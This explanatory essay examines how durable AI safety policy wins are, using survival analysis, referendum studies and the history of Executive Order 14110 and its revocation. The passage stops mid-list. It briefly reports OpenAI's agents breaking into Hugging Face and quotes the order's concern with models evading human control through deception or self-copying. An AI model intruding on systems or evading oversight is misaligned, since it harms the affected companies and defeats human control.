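# Durability of AI safety policy wins as a measure of influence

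## What counts as a win and what counts as lasting

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the most powerful AI models to share their safety test results with the US government. Jones (2023), in *Biden shocks Big Tech with an executive order*, quoted a business professor who called the order "the first time where the government is ahead of things". Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. In September 2025, California's governor signed a law, now in force, that covers much the same companies.

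Groups that campaign for AI safety had reason to claim both as wins. They have two wins if we count announcements, but only one if we count what remains. It is an open question which count better measures their influence, and answering it requires first defining what counts as a win and when a win has ended.

### AI safety advocacy and the dispute over its influence

AI safety advocacy means organised efforts to make governments and companies reduce severe risks from advanced AI, such as loss of control over AI systems, AI-aided weapons and large cyberattacks. Other groups work on discrimination, privacy and similar harms under the name of AI ethics, and the two camps do not get on. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) retells how the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought the two terms meant nearly the same thing until he joined the field and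 learned that the communities "despise each other".

Much of the money and many of the people in AI safety advocacy come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good. Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023) described the whole field as interwoven with the movement. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, objects in AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that equating the two would be false, and that global health still gets much more of the movement's money than AI does. Both can be right, because AI safety may receive only a modest share of the movement's resources and still depend heavily on them.

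That is why two shocks to effective altruism's reputation also hurt the campaign for AI rules. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been the public face of the movement, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Semafor counted three of the board's six members as having deep ties to the movement.

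Commentators disagreed about whether advocates lost influence as a result. In a Bloomberg column reprinted by the Irish Times as *To make artificial intelligence safer, use it more* (2024), the economist Tyler Cowen declared that the AI safety movement had died in May 2024. He put its peak at March 2023, when many prominent people signed an unsuccessful petition for a six-month pause in AI development. As evidence of its death, he cited a Senate working group more interested in research money and a lead over China than in restrictions, a spring of competing product launches, and calm stock markets. The blogger Zvi, in *AI #65*, called the claim extremely badly timed but left his argument for another week. Leicht, in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, took a position between them, arguing that advocates had come closer to winning than most people ever do but lacked the political leverage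 to succeed.

By the autumn of 2026, most claims were that AI safety advocates were gaining influence rather than losing it. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* (Zvi) reports that lawmakers were seeking out people they used to avoid. When Nate Soares, an advocate who had struggled for years to get their attention, arrived to meet one representative, about six came. The same post cites polling in which 64% of voters thought AI could threaten humanity's survival, though the issue ranked only 22nd of 39 in importance. Trump's officials had also begun to attack effective altruism by name. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) interprets those attacks as an attempt to discredit worry about AI before it led to legislation.

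Nearly all of this evidence (petitions, polls, meetings, insults) is about attention. Very little is about rules, and the two can diverge. FTX had been bankrupt for almost a year when Biden signed his order, and OpenAI's board fired Altman eighteen days after the signing. So the White House was adopting some of what advocates wanted in the same year that their best-known associates were doing the most damage to their reputation. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, came somewhat closer to measuring policy by reading texts the G7 governments issued. It found that an early code of conduct emphasized risk mitigation and that papers from 2024 gave more space to AI's benefits, though such a change in tone falls far short of repealing a rule.

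### Policy wins and attribution

A policy win is a measure that AI safety advocates had sought and that a government or company adopts, whether or not the advocates caused it. The pause petition was not a win, despite the attention it drew, because no government adopted a pause. Biden's order counts as one, at least in part. Daniel Colson, who runs the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, described the order as a positive step for people who had been calling for safety and regulation, according to CMSWire. Such praise is weaker evidence than a demand made beforehand, since anyone can welcome a measure they had no part in.

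The words "in part" matter because large measures serve several constituencies at once. The order also dealt with worker displacement and discrimination, which are AI ethics concerns. The provisions that respond to AI safety advocacy are the duty to report test results, the work assigned to the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security on chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and the standards for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weak points. Safety advocates deserve credit only for those provisions.

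Attribution is a separate claim and much harder to prove. It means that without the advocates, the measure would not have happened, or would have come later or been weaker. The order had other supporters. OpenAI thanked the administration for its leadership, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called the order "another critical step forward" in a collection of tributes that The White House (2023) published. Colson's own institute reported that 69% of voters supported it. The institute is an interested party, but the margin was large. With this much support, the order might well have been issued without AI safety advocates, and we can't determine from its text whether it would have been.

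The definition leaves out whatever advocates prevent. If they help defeat a bill that would have overridden state AI laws, the count of wins does not change, because no new measure is created. The effect appears only later, when those state laws last longer than they would have if the bill had passed.

### What it takes to undo a measure

The instruments below run from the easiest to undo to the hardest.

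| Instrument | Who can end it | What that takes |
|---|---|---|
| Company policy | The company | A new version of the document |
| Promise to a government | The company | Ceasing to keep it, and putting up with complaints |
| Executive order | The president | A signature, with effect the same day |
| Agency rule | The agency, a court or Congress | Usually a fresh rulemaking with public comment, and reasons that hold up in court |
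| Statute | The legislature or a court | Majorities in the legislature and the executive's signature, or enough votes to override a veto; for a state law, a federal law that displaces it also suffices |

The upper half of the ranking is based on American constitutional practice. The Federation of American Scientists' *What Can President Trump "Undo"?* summarised advice from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, when Trump first succeeded Barack Obama. The advice was that how easily a policy can be reversed depends on the form in which the previous government issued it. A president can revoke a predecessor's executive order immediately but cannot repeal a statute alone.

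The bottom two rungs, a company's own policy and a promise to a government, are close together. The promise ranks higher mainly because someone outside the company can notice a breach. After the OpenAI crisis, Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who had put millions into AI safety groups and AI startups, told Semafor that it exposed "the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes" and that the world should not rely on them. He meant a company's board structure, but a written policy has the same weakness, since the people it restrains can rewrite it.

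A measure can be legally binding and still be easy to undo. An executive order is a written directive by which a president shapes policy, and Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, explains that no statute gives presidents a general power to issue one. Biden's AI order, however, drew on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives presidents emergency powers over industry. This made its reporting duty binding, whereas the companies' promises of July 2023 had been voluntary, but it did not protect the order from the next president. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* gives an older example. The first President Bush ordered federal contractors to tell employees that they need not join a union. Bill Clinton reversed the order in February 1993, the second President Bush reversed Clinton's decision in February 2001, and Obama reversed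 Bush's in January 2009, each within weeks of taking office.

People saw the weakness of Biden's AI order the day he signed it. Common Dreams quoted a consumer advocate saying that White House measures were "no substitute for agency regulation and legislative action". AP's *Biden signs executive order creating rules for artificial intelligence development* (2023) described the order as early guardrails that legislation could strengthen.

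Still, the ranking shows only how hard a measure is to undo, not how likely someone is to undo it. Wilhelm, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, cites an adviser to George W. Bush who said in 2008 that future presidents would have to "repeal or live with" one of Bush's orders. If they do nothing, the order stays in force. An order with little opposition can therefore outlast a statute that a new majority strongly opposes.

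Some measures fit the table only roughly. Britain and the United States each set up an institute to test AI models without passing a statute, so a new minister or department head can close or rename it by announcement. Those institutes belong beside the executive order. The European Union's AI Act belongs with the statutes because amending it requires the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments.

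### Formal and functional survival

A measure has formal survival if its text is still in force. It has functional survival if the activity it created continues, whatever has happened to the text or the name. For example, an institute can be renamed and keep testing models. A law can also stay on the books while nobody enforces it. This second case is harder for anyone counting wins, because a search of the statute book will show the law as still in force.

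Six signs help to tell these conditions apart: legal force, remit, money, staff, access to models and published output. A measure with legal force formally survives as long as it keeps that force. A company's policy or a minister's announcement never had legal force, so it formally survives as long as it has not been withdrawn.

The other five bear mostly on function. Remit means the risks and tasks that a measure covers, and a government can narrow an institute's remit without cutting its budget. Money and staff change at different speeds, since people can leave within weeks and a budget usually runs to the end of the year. Access to models means whether AI companies still provide their systems for testing, how early they do so, and how much of the inner workings they reveal. For a testing body, access probably matters more than the size of its staff, because evaluators can't do their work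 without a model to test. Published output covers test reports, guidance and the disclosures that a law requires from companies. Outsiders can easily check this output but can also easily misread it, because a body that shifts towards classified work will publish less while doing as much.

Not every sign applies to every measure. A disclosure law may need hardly any staff, and a company's policy has no budget line. The signs that do apply will sometimes conflict, such as when funding rises but the remit narrows. Averaging them would hide the conflict, so it is better to record it and then ask whether anyone still does what advocates wanted the measure to bring about.

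### Four scores

All four scores start from a weight, a judgement of how much a measure matters, but they differ in how they account for time.

The announcement total is the summed weight of all measures announced in a period. Measures stay in the total even if they are later revoked, so Biden's order still counts in full. The peak level is the highest summed weight of measures in force on any one day. It measures how far advocates got at their best, and later losses don't lower it.

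The surviving level is the summed weight of measures in force on a chosen date. It treats a revoked order like one that was never signed, which understates the order's effect if companies kept the habits they adopted while it was in force. Policy-years partly correct for this by multiplying a measure's weight by the years it was in force, so a revoked order gets credit only for the years before it was revoked.

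Each score has its own bias. A law that a governor has signed but that has not yet taken effect counts only toward the announcement total. Policy-years favour older policies, so a weak policy that nobody challenges can outscore a strong recent one. Counting before a policy ends also leaves out the policy-years it has yet to accumulate. The peak, surviving and policy-year scores also depend on whether the person counting goes by the policy's text or by its activity.

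### The changes of government

A measure that has met only the government that created it has not shown much staying power. A change of government is a change in the party or person that controls an executive or a legislature, and four of them test the measures adopted since 2022:

- 5 July 2024, United Kingdom. Keir Starmer becomes prime minister after Labour defeats the Conservatives in a general election.
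- 20 January 2025, United States. Trump, a Republican, succeeds Biden, Democrat. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists Executive Order 14110 among 78 orders and memoranda that he revoked that day.
- 20 July 2026, United Kingdom. Andy Burnham succeeds Starmer, as ABC News' *Andy Burnham becomes UK's next prime minister* (2026) reported. Labour stays in power and there is no general election.
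- 3 January 2027, United States. A new Congress begins, the date given in KSL's *Democrats usher in a new era with their resounding sweep*, with Democratic majorities in both chambers and Trump still president.

Surviving the US presidential transition of January 2025 was a harder test for a policy measure than surviving Andy Burnham's arrival as UK prime minister in July 2026. The new US president wanted his predecessor's work gone and could remove much of it by signing orders. Burnham inherited his own party's programmes, and 379 of Labour's 403 members of parliament had nominated him, according to Legit.ng's *Andy Burnham Becomes UK Prime Minister After Meeting King Charles III*.

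The new Congress is a different kind of test because it changes who can pass and block statutes but leaves executive orders in place. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports Democratic majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, and Trump has already promised to become "Mr. Veto" (NPR, *Democrats win full control of Congress*, 2026). Democrats will be able to block a federal law that would displace state AI laws, but they will need many Republican votes to pass a law of their own against his wishes.

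These dates make the contrast between Biden's order and California's law less clear. The order lasted just under fifteen months and ended with the first change of president. As of December 2026, the California law is about that old, counting from its signature, and has not yet been through a change of governor.

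## How long public policies usually last

Biden's order lasted fifteen months in total, while California's law has lasted fifteen months so far and nobody knows when it will end. Any comparison between measures that have ended and measures still in force has this problem. Statisticians handle it with survival analysis, a set of methods widely used to study medical patients and machine parts. Political scientists have applied these methods to executive orders, and their results give a base rate for judging whether an AI measure ended unusually early.

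### Lifetimes, hazard rates and censored observations

A measure's lifetime runs from the day it takes effect to the day it ends. The hazard rate is the chance that a measure still in force ends in the next period, such as the next year. A measure still in force at the time of the count is a censored observation. Its final lifetime is unknown, but it is at least as long as its present age.

Take five invented measures:

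| Measure | Years in force so far | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Ended |
| B | 3 | Ended |
| C | 2 | Still in force |
| D | 4 | Still in force |
| E | 4 | Still in force |

Averaging only A and B, the two measures that have ended, gives a lifetime of two years, which is far too low. C has already lasted that long, D and E have lasted twice as long, and all three are still in force. No lifetime longer than four years can be complete yet, because the oldest measure is four years old, so the measures that have ended are bound to be the short-lived ones. Averaging all five ages gives 2.8 years, but this is also too low because it treats C, D and E as if they had ended on the day of the count.

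Survival analysis uses each measure for as long as it has been observed. All five measures entered their first year and one ended, so the hazard rate for that year is 1/5. Four went through a second year and none ended. C then leaves the calculation because it hasn't had a third year yet. Of the remaining three, one ended in the third year, a hazard rate of 1/3. The chance that a measure lasts beyond three years is the product of its chances of surviving each year, 4/5 × 1 × 2/3, or about 53%. Using only A and B, the two measures that ended, would give an estimate of zero.

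A cruder calculation divides the number of endings by the total time in force. Two endings in 14 policy-years is one per seven policy-years, so the average lifetime would be seven years if the hazard rate never changed. But nobody has observed any of the five policies past its fourth year, and two endings are very little evidence. Both problems are just as serious for real AI measures, nearly all of which are young.

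To find out why some measures end sooner than others, researchers often use the Cox model:

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(βx)

Here h(t) is the hazard rate at age t, and h₀(t) is the baseline shared by all measures of that age. The trait x might be 1 if the current president opposes the one who signed the order and 0 if not. The researcher estimates β from the data. If e^β is 1.5, an order under an opposing president has a hazard rate 50% higher than an order of the same age under a president who isn't opposed. The baseline can change with age in any way, but the model assumes that the ratio stays the same at every age and, in its standard form, that one order's end doesn't cause another's.

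### Executive orders since 1937

*To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (Thrower, 2017) uses survival analysis to study how long executive orders from 1937 to 2013 lasted. It distinguishes fixed traits of an order, such as its legal basis, from political conditions that change, such as who is president.

Thrower predicted that presidents would revoke more orders from ideological opponents and fewer orders with strong legal authority. Strong authority usually means a specific grant of power from Congress rather than the president's general powers under the Constitution. According to Knowt's *Political Determinants of Executive Order Longevity*, a set of student notes on her article, Thrower expected such authority to protect an order even under an opposing president. She reported that the data supported her theory. In a later essay, *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy*, she added that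 orders made during conflict between the branches of government had proved more durable, which she attributed to higher quality and broader consensus.

*Executive action that lasts* (Lowande and Poznansky, 2024) corrected Thrower's data and extended them to January 2021. The supplement describes errors such as 65 orders for which the dataset named the wrong revoking president, but these errors mattered less than the choice of model. Adding or dropping control variables could make each of the main effects positive, negative or too uncertain to call. The effect of disagreement between presidents was the most robust. The paper also points out that the orders aren't independent, since one new order can revoke dozens of old ones. Legal authority is partial protection at best, since Biden's AI order was revoked even though it invoked the Defense Production Act.

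Lowande and Poznansky therefore asked a simpler question: did a president revoke the order during the next full presidential term? They also added a trait that earlier work had left out, which is whether an order does something that a successor can't easily reverse. They counted an order as hard to reverse if it did any of the following:

- released assets or people the government couldn't get back, for example by selling land or declassifying secrets
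- physically moved or altered property, as in military construction
- assigned assets or staff to a specific purpose, such as deploying troops or setting land aside for wildlife

An order that created an advisory commission or set a procedure for later decisions did not count as hard to reverse, even if it later led to something permanent. A computer sorted 63% of the orders by phrases in their titles, and the researchers read the rest without seeing the date or the president's name. Two people independently coded a sample of 200 orders and agreed on about 89% of them. About 41% of all orders counted as hard to reverse.

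Presidents had revoked 26% of the roughly 6,500 orders, including 30% of the easily reversed ones and 21% of the others. An order's average chance of being revoked in the next full term was 11%. That chance was about 4.5 percentage points higher under an opposing successor and about 3 points higher if the signing president's party controlled Congress at the time. It was about 6.6 points lower for hard-to-reverse orders. An opposing president seemed to raise the risk mainly for easily reversed orders, but the difference between the two groups was too uncertain to rely on.

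Presidents from the signer's party made most revocations, and in 29% of cases presidents revoked their own orders, so not every revocation is an attack on a predecessor.

The article's best example is an order that kept much of its effect after it was revoked. In 2015 Obama ordered local police forces to return tracked armoured vehicles, grenade launchers and some other military surplus, and the Defense Department scrapped most of what came back. Trump revoked the order in 2017, but police did not get more equipment. The value of controlled equipment in circulation fell from about $1.17 billion at the end of Obama's presidency to $1.13 billion by the end of 2018. By contrast, Obama's 2009 order to close the prison at Guantanamo Bay was in force for years while the prison stayed open.

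AI measures seldom produce a permanent result, such as a scrapped vehicle. A developer has to report test results for every new model, so the reports can stop once the duty ends. A government institute with its own staff and equipment is harder to reverse, though a successor can give the same people different work. AI measures resemble most recent orders in this respect. Until the early 1950s most orders were hard to reverse, but since Ronald Reagan's presidency only about one in five has been. The 74% survival figure covers the whole period since 1937, so it probably overstates how often modern orders survive.

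Estimates of how long presidential orders last also depend heavily on which changes count as an ending. Lowande and Poznansky warn in the supplement that presidents choose whether to call an earlier order "revoked", "amended", "superseded" or "nullified". No procedure forces them to use a particular term, and the meanings have shifted over time. The manuscript *Between Two Fires* reports that presidents revoked 31% of orders from 1949 to 2013, amended 21% and superseded 9%, with some orders in more than one group. Half had been altered in some way. Most amendments were small, and fewer than 1% amounted to rewriting the order. Counting only orders labelled "revoked" would therefore miss some endings, while counting every amendment would include many orders that stayed largely intact.

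### The revocations of 2025

The historical rates are a poor guide to what happened to Biden's orders. Lawfare's *Understanding Executive Orders 14148 and 14236* counted 91 that Trump revoked in January and February 2025, 67 of them through one order he signed on his first day. Executive Order 14110, on AI, was among the 67.

The count covers only executive orders, while the White House's list of 78 rescissions that day also included presidential memoranda, which explains the difference between 78 and 67. Lawfare's figure of 91 excludes revocations of older presidents' orders, such as Lyndon Johnson's 1965 order against discrimination by federal contractors. It also stops before March, when Trump revoked at least three more Biden orders, including one that raised the minimum wage for federal contractors to $15 an hour.

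Biden issued 162 executive orders, numbered 13985 to 14146. Trump revoked 56% of them within six weeks of taking office, 41% in a single order. Lowande and Poznansky found an average of 11% over a full term, or 15.5% after adding their 4.5 percentage points for a president of the opposing party.

Earlier handovers were much milder. The first three rows below come from *Between Two Fires* and the last two from Lawfare:

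| New president | Predecessor's orders revoked | Period |
|---|---|---|
| George W. Bush | 25 | First year, 2001 |
| Barack Obama | 9 | 2009 |
| Donald Trump, first term | 11 | On taking office, 2017 |
| Joe Biden | 42 | First 100 days, 2021 |
| Donald Trump, second term | 91 | January and February 2025 |

The periods differ in length, but the shortest has by far the most revocations. Biden's 42 revocations already covered about a fifth of the 220 orders Trump signed in his first term. Five handovers are too few to establish a general pattern, though Lawfare expects presidents to keep revoking their predecessors' orders whenever power changes parties.

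In 1986 Reagan revoked more than 360 executive orders at once, about 23% of all the revocations in Thrower's original data. That is more than Trump revoked in his first-day order, although Lawfare calls Trump's the most extensive set of revocations ever issued in one order. Reagan's White House described the orders it revoked as "obsolete or inactive", and revoking them reversed very little policy, whereas Trump's list included orders that agencies were still carrying out. A count of revocations can therefore mix the removal of outdated orders with the dismantling of a predecessor's programme.

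A little over half of the orders that Biden signed and Trump inherited were revoked, so revocation of the AI order was the more common outcome for its group.

The base rate for agencies should be estimated separately, because an office can outlast the order that created it. *Between Two Fires* cites 2004 work by the political scientists Carpenter and Lewis on how long agencies last. Researchers have to decide what counts as an ending, which is harder for an organisation than for a document. A count of abolished agencies would treat the Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service, which helps settle labour disputes, as having survived, though Lawfare reports that cuts in 2025 removed 95% of its staff and left four mediators.

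### State policies after close referendums

A survival rate measures how long policies last, but not what would have happened without them. A law might stay in force for fifty years and still have made little difference if the legislature would otherwise have passed the same law two years later.

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff tried to measure that difference in a paper he wrote at Stanford. He checked whether more than 800 US state policies that voters had decided in close referendums since 1900, or versions of them, were in place decades later. Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023) reproduces the abstract.

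Freitas-Groff used a regression discontinuity design, which here compares proposals that narrowly passed with ones that narrowly failed, all within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold. A proposal that got 50.5% of the vote had nearly the same support as one that got 49.5%, and the weather or a late advertisement could have swapped their results, but only the first became law. Across hundreds of such cases, the two groups should be alike in everything except having passed, so a later difference between them is the effect of passing.

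Passing a referendum raised the chance that the policy was in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. This effect is the difference between policies that narrowly passed and those that narrowly failed. After a century, the survival rate of those that passed was just under 80%, but just under 40% of those that failed were also in force, because supporters had got them enacted later. Most of these later enactments came in the first few years and decades after the vote.

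*The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) used the same design on local referendums about preserving land. Municipalities where a proposal had barely failed later held about 0.5 more referendums than those where one had barely passed. Because campaigners who lose narrowly try again, a simple survival rate exaggerates what a victory achieved.

Freitas-Groff found few traits that predicted persistence. Persistence was similar across policy topics and political leanings, and it did not vary with a policy's projected cost or a subjective rating of its importance. It was stronger when he excluded policies that had arguably become obsolete, and somewhat weaker for policies that directly affected many people or had received a lot of news coverage before the election season. Taxes, where the parties can bargain over the amount, also showed signs of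 weaker persistence.

Freitas-Groff thinks referendum results last because people stop paying attention. A referendum takes place when interest in its subject is unusually high. Interest then falls, and nobody takes the trouble to repeal what passed or revive what failed. He found no evidence that policies last because voters come to like them. Funders in effective altruism had often assumed that a policy victory keeps the policy in force for about five extra years, which Freitas-Groff thought too low by more than a factor of ten.

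AI measures differ from his sample, mostly in ways that suggest they will not last as long. If policies persist because attention fades, AI rules are less likely to last, since public and political interest in AI was still growing in 2026. Attention reduced persistence only modestly in his data, but presumably few of those referendums concerned an industry that changed so quickly. Technology can also make a rule irrelevant without repeal. A law that applies only above a fixed amount of computing power may remain in force long after developers have found ways to build dangerous systems with less.

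How long a policy lasts also depends on its legal form. State AI laws are the closest match to the referendums Freitas-Groff studied, although legislators passed them and Congress can preempt them. He saw a similar pattern in smaller samples of state and federal legislation, but proposals that failed in Congress often passed later in a weaker form, so a federal victory would be worth less than the referendum figures suggest. He had no comparable estimate for company policies and guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that they don't last as long as public ones. His headline estimates cover periods of at least 20 years, while the measures in the AI record all date from 2022 or later, so his figures offer little help in predicting whether those measures will survive the next election.

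## Executive Order 14110 and its revocation

Executive Order 14110 was in force for 448 days, from 30 October 2023 to 20 January 2025. Trump revoked it as one entry in a long list of revocations. Federal agencies had spent more than a year acting on the order, and revoking it did not automatically undo what they had done. In June 2026 Trump signed a new AI order, which brought back a weaker form of government review.

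### The duty to report

The strongest part of Biden's order was section 4.2, which told the Commerce Department to make AI developers report to the government. The duty covered "dual-use foundation models". The order's text, in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines these as broadly applicable models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns during training) that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A model also counted if someone could easily modify it to perform well at them. The order gave three examples of such tasks:

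- making it much easier for non-experts to design or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, for powerful cyberattacks
- evading human control through deception or concealment

Adding safeguards did not take a model outside the definition.

Companies that were developing such a model, or showed that they intended to, had to report their training runs, including planned ones, and how they protected those runs from attack. They had to report who held the model's weights, the parameters needed to run a copy, and how they secured the weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests and what they had done in response.

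Under the order, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance on how to run those tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any red-team testing they had done on biological weapons, software exploits, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. A company that had never tested whether its model could copy itself therefore had no result to report on that ability.

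Under a second requirement, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and computing power to the government.

It is hard to know before training whether a model will be dangerous, so the order used computing power as a stand-in. Commerce could set and update the technical conditions. Until it did, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. The threshold for clusters was a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster of that size could in theory complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in just under twelve days, although real training runs fall well short of theoretical capacity.

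Section 4.2 did not require companies to get permission to release a model. If a model's test results were alarming, the developer had to report them but could still release it.

The Defense Production Act, which made the duty binding, lets the president obtain information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. Commerce therefore had to present an AI safety measure as a survey of the defence industry. In its proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), the department's Bureau of Industry and Security argued that makers of military equipment, signals intelligence devices and cybersecurity software were coming to rely on AI, and that the government needed to know who was building the most capable models and whether those models were reliable and secure. One stated purpose was to find out whether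 the government should "stimulate development" of such models. The bureau's last argument was that enemies might use AI to develop weapons. Using an existing statute let Biden avoid a vote in Congress, so Congress never approved this particular duty.

The bureau sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline. On 11 September it proposed a permanent rule requiring developers and owners of large clusters to report every quarter on their activities and their plans for the next six months. A company that no longer met the conditions would have to file seven quarterly reports confirming that nothing had changed before it could stop. The law firm Akin Gump's summary, *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, noted that the bureau would send follow-up questions after each notification. The proposal kept the order's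 10²⁶ threshold but raised the minimum networking speed for covered clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits per second.

The public had until 11 October to comment. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, still listed the rule as unfinished, based on a copy from mid-November. Companies had had the survey for 360 days when Trump revoked the order. The bureau promised to keep their submissions confidential, which makes it very hard for outsiders to tell whether the reports ever changed a decision.

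### The other safety provisions

Section 4 also assigned work to several agencies. NIST had 270 days to write guidance on generative AI, secure software development for the most capable models, and red-teaming. It also had to start developing ways to evaluate dangerous capabilities, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity. The Department of Energy had to plan and, as far as its funds allowed, build tools to test whether a model's outputs posed nuclear, biological, chemical or infrastructure threats. The tools were also meant to assess the somewhat more capable systems expected in the near future.

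The order also required the Commerce Department to propose regulations that would make American cloud companies report when a foreign person used their computers to train a large model that could be used for cyberattacks. This provision relied on emergency economic powers and built on Executive Order 13984, which Trump had signed on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term.

The order came closest to regulation in its provisions on critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to incorporate NIST's existing AI Risk Management Framework, a guide for organisations that build or use AI, into safety guidelines for infrastructure operators. Officials then had 240 days to take steps towards making all or part of the guidelines mandatory. If the department used its full 180 days, the second deadline would have fallen on 23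 December 2024, four weeks before Trump took office. A slow timetable is risky for any executive order signed late in a presidential term, and making these guidelines mandatory would have needed further action by each regulator.

The parts of the order that count as wins for AI safety advocacy are in Section 4. The best clue that advocates influenced the wording is the loss-of-control example in the definition of a dual-use model. An official concerned only with ordinary cybersecurity would have had little reason to ask companies about models that copy themselves or deceive their overseers.

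### Revocation and review

Executive Order 14148 (Federal Register, 2025) lists Biden's AI order between one on COVID-19 vaccination rules for federal workers and one on sanctions over the West Bank. Its opening section justifies the revocations by attacking diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism", and does not mention AI. It is impossible to tell from the list alone whether Trump objected to the AI order's reporting duty, to its sections on discrimination or only to the fact that Biden had issued it.

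Trump gave a reason three days later in Executive Order 14179, which describes existing AI policies as "barriers to American AI innovation". The order (Federal Register, 2025) made it national policy to sustain and enhance America's dominance in AI. It also called for AI systems free from "ideological bias" and gave officials 180 days to write an action plan.

The second order, Executive Order 14179, was necessary because revocation ends a president's instructions to agencies but doesn't withdraw the documents that agencies have issued. Executive Order 14148 had already required two White House councils to review everything done under the revoked orders. Executive Order 14179 added a review for AI alone, led by the president's science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto and his national security adviser. They had to identify any action under Biden's order that conflicted with the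 new policy or might hinder it. Agency heads would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose doing so, as far as the law allowed.

When an agency could not make the change immediately, it had to offer every exemption the existing rules permitted. An old requirement could therefore remain in the rules without having any practical effect.

The reviewers had a lot of discretion. They could see almost any requirement as an obstacle to AI dominance, but the new policy also named national security among its aims, so an official could defend testing for weapons risks on that ground.

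The two orders affected the main parts of Biden's programme differently:

| Part of the programme | What Trump's two orders did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report models and computing clusters | Revoked the order behind it, with the permanent rule still a proposal in November 2024 | Ended |
| Budget office memo M-24-10, on agencies' own use of AI | Told the office to revise it within 60 days | Replaced by M-25-21 in 2025 |
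| Chief AI officers in federal agencies | Did not mention them | Left to the budget office's new memo |
| NIST's guidance | Did not name it, but the general review applied | Continued past both orders, subject to review |
| National security memorandum of October 2024 | Kept it off the revocation list and ordered a review | Continued past the first day, subject to review |

The reporting duty is the only item in the table that clearly ended, but Trump removed the instruction and left the underlying legal authority in place. Only Congress can repeal the Defense Production Act, and Trump's list of revoked orders did not include Executive Order 13603, which had given Commerce its authority to collect information under the Act. A later president could order a new survey without new legislation if the Act is still in force.

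Executive Order 14179 specifically told the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, to revise two of its memos, M-24-10 and M-24-18, "as necessary" to fit the new policy. M-25-21 has since replaced M-24-10, so a web page that presents the older memo's requirements as binding is out of date. A replacement can repeat parts of the older memo, but those parts, including any on chief AI officers (the officials who oversee AI in each agency), now bind agencies only through the current memo. These requirements matter little for a count of AI safety wins, because the memos govern how the government uses AI and place no duty on a company training a new model.

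NIST's guidance was less exposed to revocation because companies had never been obliged to follow it. NIST had published its AI Risk Management Framework before Biden signed the order, so the framework did not depend on the order. The guidance that Biden commissioned fell within Trump's review, but a published guideline can still be useful after the order that requested it is revoked. The revocation did end the instruction to move towards making such guidelines mandatory for critical infrastructure.

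The national security memorandum is harder to classify. Trump's list includes several presidential memoranda but not this one. In Executive Order 14148, Trump instead directed the national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend within 45 days which ones to rescind. The memorandum's absence from the list therefore shows only that Trump did not revoke it on his first day. These two orders alone are not enough to count it, or NIST's guidance, as surviving.

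### The order of 2 June 2026

Trump returned to the subject after AI's cybersecurity capabilities improved sharply. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that in April 2026 a preview of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a possible order. An early, unsigned draft would reportedly have made government vetting mandatory. In May, Trump abandoned another draft that would have given the government 90 days of access to each model.

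On 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409, with a voluntary review of up to 30 days. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, called the shorter period "a game changer", according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). He argued that companies could now take part without delaying a release, because they could continue their other preparations during the review, and said lawyers had assured him the 30 days were calendar days. Companies can more easily accept a review that doesn't delay a release, but it leaves officials little time to respond if they find something dangerous.

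The order's text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up the process. It works in four steps:

1. The government develops a classified benchmark for measuring how capable an AI model is at advanced cyber tasks, and sets a threshold.
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on is above the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides whether it is a "covered frontier model".
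3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
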